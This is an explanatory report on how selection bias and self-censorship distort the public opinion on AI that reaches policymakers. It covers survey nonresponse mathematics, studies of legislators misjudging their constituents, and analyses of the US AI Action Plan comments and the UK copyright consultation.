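# Self-censorship and selection effects in the public opinion on AI that reaches policymakers

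## How public opinion on AI reaches policymakers and where it is distorted

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of views across a population about what the technology will do, how quickly companies should develop it and what the law should forbid. Legislators and regulators consider it when they write rules, and AI companies consider it when they decide how their products should behave. None of them can observe it directly, so they rely on letters, consultation responses, forum posts, poll tables and customer surveys, all of which come from people who had a reason and a way to speak.

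Selection bias and self-censorship make the opinion on AI that reaches policymakers differ from public opinion as a whole. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who are heard hold different views from those who are not. Self-censorship is withholding one's true opinion from an audience one expects to disagree. Survey researchers have studied both for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI, and some of the best evidence still comes from elections and vaccination.

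### The channels

Contacting officials directly, by letter, telephone or meeting, takes time and some knowledge of whom to approach. On AI, officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who developed the technology or invested in it, as Aaronson and Moreno observe in *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of how three governments asked their citizens about AI.

A public consultation is a government's open call for comments on a proposal. Participants are self-selected, and few people take part. The calls that Aaronson and Moreno compared drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, where 42 came from academia. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and Weber collected 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations, or about 67 for each.

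Online forums and social media supply far more opinion, with less control over who contributes. People who post tend to hold relatively extreme positions, and likes and shares make extreme minority views even more prominent, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023), a review of research on how groups misjudge themselves.

Polls ask a sample of people the same questions. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up or clicked through to take surveys, usually for payment. Pollsters can correct some of the imbalance in either kind by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as age and education. Much research on AI opinion lacks these safeguards. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*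 (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen partly by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. People are invited by lottery, but they decide whether to spend the time taking part.

AI companies also study their own users, through surveys and records of how people use their products. These studies leave out people who don't use the products. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that only 49% of US adults, and 23% of those aged 65 and over, used chatbots in February 2026. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason.

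### Three kinds of loss

Some people never take part, which is called nonresponse when they were invited to a survey. Others take part but give no opinion on a question, for example by answering "don't know", which is called item nonresponse. Still others give an opinion they do not hold. One common cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer they think others will approve of.

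Self-censorship can produce any of these losses. An employee who likes AI but expects her colleagues to disapprove might stay out of the staff discussion, tick "not sure" on the survey, or write that she is worried like everyone else. The published result may look much the same in each case, but the remedy differs. More reminders might bring in someone who stayed away, but someone who answered falsely needs a more private way to reply.

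In election polling, it can be hard to tell nonresponse from concealment. Polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and again in 2024. His voters may have answered less often, or some may have answered but concealed their choice (the "shy Trump supporter" hypothesis). Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, treats the 2024 gap as nonresponse. That may well be right, but the calculation starts from the total error, and either explanation would produce such an error.

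Silence also affects what people believe about each other. The spiral of silence is the theory that people who think they are in the minority fall silent, which makes their view look rarer and silences more of them. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group share a mistaken belief about what the group thinks. Miller retells an early case from around 1930, when the psychologist Daniel Katz surveyed American college students. Most White fraternity members said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them because they believed most other members objected.

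Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with false consensus, which is the tendency to assume that others share one's own view. Miller distinguishes them by what a researcher would measure. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others, while pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the group's average guess and the truth. Suppose that 60% of a town wants stricter rules on AI. Supporters of the rules guess, on average, that 45% of the town wants them, and opponents guess 25%. The 20-point difference between the two camps' guesses is false consensus. The average guess across the town is 37%, and its 23-point shortfall from the true figure is pluralistic ignorance. Both errors can therefore occur together, and an official who asked residents what "people round here" think would get an average estimate of 37% when the true figure is 60%.

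### How large the error can be

For people who never take part, there is a general formula. Let *y* be a person's opinion, scored 1 for wanting stricter AI rules and 0 for not wanting them, and let *p* be that person's chance of taking part. The expected gap between the survey's result and the true share is then, to a close approximation:

bias = Cov(*p*, *y*) / average *p*

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is the average of *p* times *y* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people who hold the opinion are more likely to take part, negative when they are less likely, and zero when taking part is unrelated to the opinion. When it is zero, even a very low response rate does not bias the estimate.

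In a hypothetical population, the 40% who want stricter rules answer surveys at a rate of 6%, while everyone else answers at 4%. A pollster sends 10,000 invitations at random. About 4,000 reach people who want stricter rules, and 240 of them answer. The other 6,000 reach everyone else, and 240 of them answer too. The survey therefore finds 50% support for stricter rules, although actual support is 40%.

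The formula gives the same figure. The average chance of answering is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.048. The average of *p* times *y* is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024. The covariance is therefore 0.024 − 0.048 × 0.4 = 0.0048, and dividing by 0.048 gives 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This error arises even though everyone who answered told the truth and the invitations went to a perfect probability sample.

Sending more invitations does not reduce this error. With a million invitations, 48,000 people answer and 24,000 of them want stricter rules, so the survey still shows 50%. The margin of error shrinks from about 4.5 points to about 0.4, but the result is still 10 points from the truth. A random sample of 24 people would typically miss by the same amount if everyone in it answered.

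The response rate alone is a poor guide to how biased a poll is. Response rates of 60% and 40% would produce the same 50% result as rates of 6% and 4%, because the bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. A very high overall rate does limit the bias. If 90% of people answered, the worst possible pattern could only move the true 40% to somewhere between 33% and 44%. Modern polls have much lower response rates. In the Pew survey, 87% of the panel members Pew sampled replied, but Gottfried and colleagues also report that, at earlier stages, 12% responded to recruitment, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join and 40% of the joiners were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives 3%. At that level, a difference of one percentage point between the two groups' response rates, 3.6% against 2.6%, would turn 40% into 48% before any weighting.

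That calculation is not evidence that Pew's results are off by 8 points. Pew weights its answers by age, education, party, frequency of internet use, religion, volunteering and several other traits, which removes the part of the error those traits account for. It does not weight by interest in AI, so if people with stronger views on AI are more likely to answer than people who match them on every weighted trait, that error remains.

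### What happens when someone can check

Nobody has a true count of the people who want stricter AI rules, so the size of the error in an AI poll is usually unknown. The error in a vaccination survey can be measured, because health authorities count doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official figures. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and by May 2021 overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 respondents per wave overstated it by 14 points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points.

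To explain the result, Bradley and colleagues used a version of the formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which replaces each person's chance of taking part with the plain fact of whether they did:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here *N* is the population size, *n* the number of respondents, σ the spread of answers in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether it appears in the data. When the population is large, even a tiny ρ can make a large survey very inaccurate. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less accurate than a simple random sample of 10. In the 2016 US election, according to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), a ρ of about −0.005 made 2.3 million survey responses no more accurate about Trump's vote share than 400 truthful answers from a random sample.

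Chooi found the same pattern in a 60,000-person survey of the 2024 election. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave only as much information as a random sample of at most 19 people, and the 88 in Wyoming as much as one of at most 17. The four thousand extra respondents in Texas therefore added almost no information. Weighting reduced the error, but the weights included the election result, which pollsters don't have in advance.

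Researchers disagree about how far this discredits large self-selected samples. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and does not help judge whether a survey can track trends. A later study of a global COVID-19 survey, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), accepts that such a sample can misstate overall levels but holds that, with care, it can still reveal relative patterns. That is plausible when the same kinds of people are missing in every place and period, which was not the case in the vaccine data. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, which distorted the trend as well as the level. Its ranking of the states matched the official one only weakly in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but fairly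 well by May (0.78). A consultation or forum that draws thousands of comments on AI deserves at least as much suspicion, since it does not invite people at random and usually does not weight their responses.

### Why opinion on AI is especially exposed

Awareness of AI varies by age, gender and income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of US adults under 30 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 55% for men and 41% for women, and 60% for people with higher incomes and 44% for those with lower incomes. People who have heard more about AI are also more likely to have an opinion on it. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 8% of those who had heard a lot were "not sure", compared with 16% of those who had heard a little and 50% of those who had heard nothing (a rough figure, since this group had only 127 people).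 Dropping the "not sure" answers therefore shifts the result towards the views of young people, men and people with higher incomes. Even people who use AI often may know little about the technology. In April 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of daily AI users, could say what "LLM" (large language model) stands for.

People mean different things by "AI." In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the same respondents which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about "AI" without disagreeing about any particular product. Dreksler and colleagues add that many survey researchers assume respondents are familiar with AI and never measure whether they are.

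Interest in the subject is probably the strongest link between people's opinions and whether they take part in a survey. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested experimentally whether interested people cooperate more, using five survey topics and five populations with known ties to them. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026) report in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* that interested people do cooperate more, and cite evidence that they also put more effort into their answers. These effects would bias a poll on AI only if interested and uninterested people held different views.

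There are signs that people willing to take part in surveys view AI more favourably than people who are not. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, asked 1,201 paid online respondents in Germany whether they would join a survey panel in which AI models supply some of the answers. The 69% who said they probably would scored 3.63 on a scale of favourable attitudes to AI, and the unwilling scored 3.13. If the remaining 31% all refused, the panel's average score would be about 0.16 too high, which is the half-point gap multiplied by the share who stay out. The study measured only stated willingness, among people who already take surveys for money, and an AI-assisted panel may deter critics of AI more than an ordinary poll would.

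*Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, compares people recruited to a panel in different ways. In 2023 the share of regular ChatGPT users was twice as high among recruits from Facebook and Instagram advertisements as among recruits from a probability sample. The two groups' attitudes to AI were closer, with an average relative difference of 15% across four statements, compared with 37% for ChatGPT use. A sample can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how many people use AI but a more accurate picture of what they think of it. In both German studies, selection probably favours people at ease with the technology, the reverse of the worked example, where people who wanted stricter rules were more willing to answer.

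## Finding out what officials already believe the public wants

Legislators and their staff usually have some idea of what their constituents want before they see a poll. They form it from letters, meetings and conversations, so selection bias in those channels can give them a mistaken belief about the public. An office that plans to gather evidence on public opinion about AI should first record what its staff think the public wants, because it is too late to find out once they have seen the figures.

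Researchers measure what officials believe the public wants by asking them what percentage of people in their district would agree with a policy. They then compare each guess with a survey estimate for the same district. The evidence comes from older issues such as gun control, immigration and health care, because surveys of officials on AI have so far used different questions.

### Estimating opinion in one district

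Few districts have polls of their own, and even a national survey of 50,000 people includes only a handful from each state legislative district. Researchers therefore estimate district opinion by multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). They first use the national survey to fit a model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, race, education, gender and place of residence. Where the survey reached few people of some kind, the model pulls their estimate towards the average for similar people and places. The researchers then use the census to find how many people of each kind live in the district, and average the predictions, weighted by those numbers. For example, if 30% of a district's adults have a degree, and the model predicts 70% support for stricter AI rules among them and 50% among everyone else, the district estimate is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%.

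Like ordinary weighting, MRP leaves in place any error caused by interest in AI, and every district's estimate would inherit it.

### How far off politicians and their staff are

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, analysed 3,765 surveys completed by sitting US state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, 1,907 in 2012 and 1,858 in 2014. About a fifth of those invited took part each time. The politicians made 11,803 estimates of public opinion on nine issues. To measure the public's actual views in 2014, Broockman and Skovron used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a survey of 56,200 Americans, and averaged its results over the districts whose politicians had replied.

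| Policy (2014) | Public support | Politicians' average estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always allowed | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 |
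| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 |

The last row looks a point out because of rounding. Politicians underestimated support for the five liberal policies and overestimated it for the two conservative ones, so all seven errors overstated their constituents' conservatism. They made the same mistake in 2012 on same-sex marriage, universal health care and abolishing federal welfare programmes.

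A faulty benchmark is unlikely to explain errors this large. The study's *Online Appendix* lists three other national polls that put support for background checks at 85% or 86%, close to the 87% in the CCES. Broockman and Skovron found much the same errors among incumbents and candidates in close races, and when they compared the guesses with the opinions of voters only. MRP estimates for each district led to the same conclusion.

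Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative the public was, but Republicans did so by more. In the *Online Appendix*, the average error, ignoring direction, was 28 points among politicians who called themselves extremely conservative, 19 among moderates and 16 among liberals. Liberals' overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out more. An early version of the study, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, put liberals' net overestimate at several points, compared with more than 20 for conservatives. On religious exemptions from covering birth control, Democrats even underestimated support for the conservative position, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Elite Misperceptions*.

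The politicians' estimates rose and fell with actual opinion in their districts, so they could often tell a more liberal district from a more conservative one. But they overestimated how conservative both were.

Senior staff in the US Congress did worse on that point. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016 and received 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6%. The staff estimated opinion in their own state or district on five policies. Of those staff, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. On repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, every Democratic staffer underestimated support and nearly every Republican overestimated it.

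Staff guesses also varied far more than opinion did. Support for carbon limits ranged from 50% to 82% across districts, while staff guesses for the five policies ranged from 0% to 100%. Within each party, the guesses mostly had no detectable relation to actual opinion. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the MRP estimates of opinion, since earlier checks against local polls suggested that the estimates for carbon limits were accurate only to within about 7 points. Even so, 72% of the staff who answered the carbon question missed by more than 7 points.

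### Who contacts officials

In follow-up interviews, congressional staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that they generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, count the messages for and against a bill, and often use the tally when recommending how to vote. Even an accurate count may misrepresent the district, because it covers only people who contacted the office. According to Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, offices also approach stakeholders for their opinions, so part of what they hear depends on whom they chose to ask.

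Broockman and Skovron suspected that unequal contact had produced the conservative error. Their *Online Appendix* gives the share of each party's supporters who said they had contacted a member of Congress:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| 1984 | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| 1988 | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| 1992 | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 2008 | 26.1% | 36.3% |
| 2012 | 18.0% | 23.1% |

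The 2008 figures come from the CCES and the others from the American National Election Studies, so the jump between 1992 and 2008 may partly reflect the change of survey. The gap between the parties within each year is safer to interpret. It was small until 1992, but by 2008 Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to have made contact. They were especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who made the larger errors. Broockman and Skovron add that politicians in earlier decades, when the two parties' contact rates were closer, did not appear to share the conservative error.

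But the party gap in contact is too small to explain the largest errors. In a district with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the 2008 rates would make Republicans 58% of those who got in touch. If every Democrat supported a policy and every Republican opposed it, an official who treated the contacts as a fair sample would put support at 42% instead of 50%, an error of 8 points. The error on background checks was 36 points. Contact could explain more of that error if opponents within each party wrote more often than supporters, which is plausible on guns, where conservative groups were well organised. But the rates in the table do not measure that, and they describe contact with Congress rather than with state legislatures.

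Evidence from other countries also weakens the idea that officials overestimate their constituents' conservatism because conservative citizens contact them more. Most of the 866 representatives interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland made the same overestimate, but the researchers found no support there for greater contact as the cause.

Organised interests may shape officials' beliefs about public opinion more than individual letter writers do. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staff who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups, relative to mass-membership citizen groups, guessed constituents' opinions less accurately. That is a correlation, and such staff may differ in other ways. But in an experiment within the same survey, staff were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents' views when it came from a business than when it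 came from ordinary constituents.

### Projecting one's own views

Officials also assume that the public agrees with them. The first section described this tendency among the public as false consensus, and many political scientists call it projection.

Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, used six surveys of Swedish members of parliament between 1985 and 2006 to separate projection from unequal contact. More than 90% of members replied each time, which leaves little room for nonresponse bias. Members said whether most of their own party's voters supported each of 24 policies. Pereira checked their answers against surveys of those voters and found that the members were right 73% of the time.

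Members were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority view among the party's supporters when white-collar voters opposed it. Disagreement by less privileged voters had no such effect, which suggests that members were hearing mainly from the better-off. The drop was about 18 points among members who never had contact with blue-collar unions and 12 among those who met them once or twice a month, although the statistical evidence for that difference was borderline.

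Members' own opinions mattered more. A typical member who agreed with the party's voters had a 90% chance of identifying the majority view, while one who disagreed had a 52% chance, barely better than chance alone. The same correlation would appear if members adopted the views their voters seemed to hold, but Pereira considers this a minor factor because politicians tend to have firm policy views.

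Unelected elites also project their own views onto the public. In *elites misperceive the public*, a podcast episode from the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Alexander Furnas discusses his research with Tim LaPira on unelected government officials, lobbyists and media figures. All of these groups believed that public opinion was closer to their own than it was. An adviser or journalist may therefore be a poor check on an official's guess about public opinion, particularly if they share the official's politics.

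### Whether one number is a fair test

Part of the error may come from the way researchers ask. Politicians often think of their constituents as groups who want different things, and when asked for one figure, they have to summarize those groups in a few seconds. In early 2024, researchers asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average resident on a left–right scale, and also to distribute twenty tokens along it, each representing 5% of residents. The single figure was too conservative by 0.67 points on average, and the average of the tokens by only 0.19. For comparison, men and women in Canada differ by about 0.5 points on the scale.

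Politicians who placed the tokens first also gave more accurate single-figure estimates afterwards, so much of the gain probably came from thinking harder. Right-leaning politicians still overestimated conservatism when they used the tokens, but by less. The task concerned general ideology and may not work as well for a specific policy. The large errors in the American studies may overstate how badly officials judge opinion when they have time to consider it.

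### What surveys of officials on AI have asked

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports a two-wave survey of local policymakers, conducted in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The officials said how they expected AI to affect their communities and the country, and what they thought of particular regulations. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with benefits for innovation and infrastructure, and a majority favoured government oversight. None of the sets of questions the paper describes is about what residents think.

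For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 US state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. About 2% responded (129 offices), and those with an interest in AI may well have been more willing to answer. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Legislators also ranked seven groups, including "members of the public", by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked both private companies and the public higher than Democrats did. The survey included no question about what members of the public want.

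More than 80% of the congressional staff in the 2016 survey rated constituents' opinions or communications as extremely or very important to their advice, but most of them misjudged those opinions. The state survey came close to testing whether legislators know the public's views, because Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions word for word from an earlier study of public and expert opinion. However, they did not ask legislators to guess the public's answers, which would have added only one line per question.

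No published study appears to have compared officials' guesses about AI opinion with a survey of the people they were guessing about. The conservative error on guns and immigration is a poor basis for predicting what such a study would find. In the state survey, the parties did not differ significantly on whether to regulate soon, although more Democrats (67%) than Republicans (38%) wanted formal regulation. If legislators project their own views onto constituents, supporters of formal rules will overestimate demand for them and opponents will underestimate it.

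Unequal contact could also lead officials to overestimate or underestimate public support for regulation. An office may think that few people want it if it hears mainly from companies opposed to it, or that nearly everyone does if it hears mainly from residents alarmed by AI. Legislators of both parties ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social implications, but academics often see the technology differently from the public. Even on the older issues, Broockman and Skovron expected that the error could shrink or reverse as different groups mobilised.

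### A test for one office

An office can run the comparison on itself in an afternoon if a suitable poll exists.

1. Choose three to five questions about specific AI rules from a poll that has published its wording and sampling method. Keep the wording unchanged.
2. Before anyone sees the results, ask the official and each member of staff to write down privately what percentage of adults in the district would give each answer, including "not sure". They can divide twenty counters among the answers instead of typing a number.
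3. Afterwards, ask for their own answers to the same questions. Asking for these first could encourage people to project.
4. Compare the guesses with an MRP estimate for the district. If there is none, use the national figure and allow for a wider margin, since the district may differ from the country.
5. Subtract the estimate from the office's average guess. Then subtract the average guess of staff who oppose a rule from that of staff who support it. A large first figure means the office as a whole is wrong about the public, and a large second one suggests projection.
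6. Sort the past year's messages and meetings on AI into residents, companies, campaign groups and academics, and mark which ones the office invited. If the guesses resemble the views of the most frequent contacts more than the poll, the office has probably mistaken its contacts for the public.

### Whether officials correct their beliefs

Pereira tested whether a prompt could improve officials' guesses. Two weeks before Switzerland's November 2018 national referendums, 2,917 local officials predicted how their municipality would vote on two proposals. One would have placed the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidized farmers who let their animals keep their horns. Pereira compared the predictions with the local votes, which are not subject to survey error.

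One randomly chosen group of officials only made predictions. A second group first guessed the make-up of the local electorate, such as the share of foreign-born citizens or of a party's supporters, then saw the official figures and took them into account. This made them 6.4 percentage points more likely than the first group to predict the majority correctly on the treaty proposal. On the horned-cow proposal, the gain was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A third group received the same figures and a warning that people tend to project their own preferences onto others. They projected less but identified the majority no more often than the second group, perhaps because about two-thirds of officials agreed with their local majority, so projecting led them to the right answer.

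The experiment measured predictions made immediately after the prompt, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasted. Other evidence on whether politicians update their beliefs is mixed. Pereira notes that Kalla and Porter (2020) obtained less optimistic results with US state legislators. In the early version of Broockman and Skovron's study, politicians appeared to learn nothing about their constituents from the election campaign. Correcting an official's belief also may not change their position. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of his research, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, but correcting the mistake did not change the politicians' opinions.

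Yet legislators sometimes act on new information about their constituents' views. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen calls from them, changed how legislators voted. A few dozen callers are unlikely to be representative of the district, so legislators who respond readily to such information can also be misled by it.

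## Reading the responses to a public consultation on AI

A government consultation may receive thousands of responses instead of a few dozen calls, but they still come only from people who decided to respond. Officials can learn from them what the objections to a proposal are and who holds them, but not what share of the public agrees with them.

### How an open call selects its respondents

To respond, people have to hear about the consultation, care about the outcome, find the time and understand the form. The UK's consultation on copyright and AI had at least 44 questions, including some on technical standards. A novelist whose union sent a briefing might finish it in an evening, but most people who simply dislike the idea of AI companies copying novels would never know the consultation was open.

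Differences between groups at each stage of responding multiply. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 1 million do creative work. Among the creative workers, 40% hear of a consultation on AI and copyright, 20% of those care enough to consider replying, and 10% of those complete the form. That is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8%, or 8,000 responses. Among the other 49 million, 2% hear of it, 2% of those care enough to consider replying, and 10% of those complete the form, which is 0.004%, or 1,960 responses. Creative workers are 2% of adults but send 80% of the responses. If 95% of them want AI companies to buy licences, and 55% of everyone else does, 87% of responses will support licensing, compared with 56% of all adults.

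A campaign can lower all these barriers at once by telling supporters about the consultation, explaining why it matters and giving them something to send, but it usually does this for only one side. Publishing the responses may also deter some people. The US government posted online the comments it received on its AI plan, and an employee whose company disagreed with them might have chosen not to write. There is no way to count such people from the responses to an open call.

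### Steps for reading the responses

1. Count the responses by type of sender, such as individuals, companies, trade associations, campaign groups, academics and public bodies. Keep employees who write for themselves apart from those who write for their employer.
2. Group identical and nearly identical texts, and calculate the totals with and without them. People who send a campaign's letter are still people, so their responses should stay in the record, but a thousand copies of a letter contain one set of arguments.
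3. List the distinct arguments and who makes them, without regard to how many people make each one. A single respondent may be the only one to notice that a rule would not work.
4. Compare the head count with a representative poll on the same question. If the poll asked something different, the comparison can suggest whether the consultation exaggerates, but not by how much.

### The comments on the US AI Action Plan

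In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments to help it write an AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 by the March deadline, compared with 326 for the earlier US call described in the first section. The request invited "interested public parties" to comment, and gave as examples academia, industry groups, private organisations and state, local and tribal governments.

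Most of the comments came from individuals, who were not on that list. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total, in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Around 40% of those were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym. More than 90% were negative, extremely short and, in the institute's judgement, without substance. About 95% of the individual submissions, some 8,850, concerned AI and copyright, and these made up 88% of everything the government received. The White House announcement listed chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research as topics, and did not mention copyright.

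American opinion on the subject was less one-sided than the comments. In *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024), YouGov asked 12,841 US adults about training AI models on the open internet, including copyrighted data. None of the three answers drew more than 44%.

Three groups of analysts then studied the comments, and each chose a different set to examine. IFP was looking for policy ideas, so it concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them and sorted these into 20 topics. The most common were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Copyright, the subject of nearly nine in ten submissions, became part of one of the 20 topics. The submissions IFP examined averaged between six and seven recommendations each, and organisations that made more recommendations got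 more weight. This method suits a search for ideas, but it does not answer the question in the title.

The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, compared the finished plan, published in July 2025, with 755 comments from organisations. It found that the plan reflected common requests for AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business, but omitted three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. A comparison that gave all 10,068 comments equal weight would have shown that the plan omitted the main concern of almost everyone who wrote. The IAPP did note that nearly all the individuals had raised copyright, but it presented the organisations' comments as "public sentiment".

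For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely. Of these, 31 came from technology companies, venture capital investors and industry associations, and none came from an individual writing alone. They then used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to label every submission in the full set by type of sender and outlook. The model discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. It placed 16 of the rest in "Big Tech", 249 in "Small Tech" and 9,318 in "Civil Society".

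That last group combined private individuals with universities, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. When Carvão and colleagues describe what civil society wants, they mostly quote organisations and stress fairness, accountability and democratic safeguards. The individuals' anger about copyright appears chiefly in a paragraph on 463 comments that had no valid second label for outlook. A reader could easily conclude that thousands of Americans had asked for measures such as bias audits.

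The paper also calls the responses a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", although the senders chose themselves.

Analyses differed even on which comments had substance. IFP's description would exclude more than 8,000 individual submissions, while the Harvard filter removed fewer than 500 from the whole set. One of the comments it removed said AI had "no place in the future of America". That is little help to someone drafting a plan, but it is a clear opinion, and removing it makes the remaining comments look more favourable to AI.

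### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the UK government asked whether AI companies should be able to train their models on copyrighted work without permission. It received a little over 11,500 responses, 10,112 of them through an online form and more than 1,400 by email. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives these results for the online form only:

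| Option | Online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the rights holder opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference indicated | 1.5% |

The emails generally leaned the same way, although some did not name an option. The government warned that the result partly reflected the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions that would allow training. The totals therefore depend heavily on how many people from each sector replied. A table showing the results for each sector would have been more informative.

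More than 3,000 responses, which the government described as just under a third, were based on template letters or survey answers circulated by interested organisations. The majority in favour of licences did not depend on them. In the worst case, with 3,800 such responses, all sent through the online form and all in favour of licences, about 5,100 of the remaining 6,300 online respondents, or 81%, would still have wanted licences. But the organisations' campaigns probably also prompted people to reply in their own words, and this calculation does not exclude those replies.

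Software can find copied text fairly easily by comparing the word sequences in every pair of responses, but edited copies are harder to find. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many responses either repeated the templates or built on them. A language model could rewrite one letter thousands of times, with hardly a phrase in common between versions. Text matching would then miss the campaign, and an analyst would have to look for other signs, such as bursts of submissions or responses that make the same points in the same order.

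The UK government promised that a human would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials did the work, roughly 144 responses each. Careful readers may notice a repeated argument, but they cannot reliably tell whether a person wrote it. Anonymous comments add to the difficulty. In the American case, some 3,700 individual submissions had no usable name, so nobody can be sure that they came from 3,700 people. This is not evidence of automation. Thousands of angry artists would also send short, similar comments, and the documented mass production in these two cases is the British use of templates. (Automated answers to opinion polls are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

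### Comparing the UK result with polls

Nobody appears to have polled a representative sample of the British public on the consultation's four options. The closest polls covered only parts of the issue.

InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* describes a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults, paid for by the publisher. 67% wanted to make AI companies pay creators for the content they had used, and 9% did not. Among those who took a side, 88% were in favour, the same figure as in the consultation. The match is partly luck, since paying for content is not the same as needing a licence in every case. But it suggests that the consultation missed the 24% of adults who took neither side, who had little reason to complete a long form about copyright.

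A differently worded question produced a less lopsided result. In YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026), 9,816 British adults chose among five answers in March 2026. The most popular answer drew 44%, and the top two together drew only 72%. When YouGov (2024) asked the same question two months before the consultation opened, the largest share was also 44%. The campaign that filled the consultation with responses seems to have changed general opinion little.

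*British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), a poll from the technology trade association CCIA, reported that supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points. Among AI users the margin was 37 points. If those users are the 68% of voters who said they used AI assistants, opponents must have led by about 35 points among everyone else, whom a survey limited to an AI company's customers would have missed.

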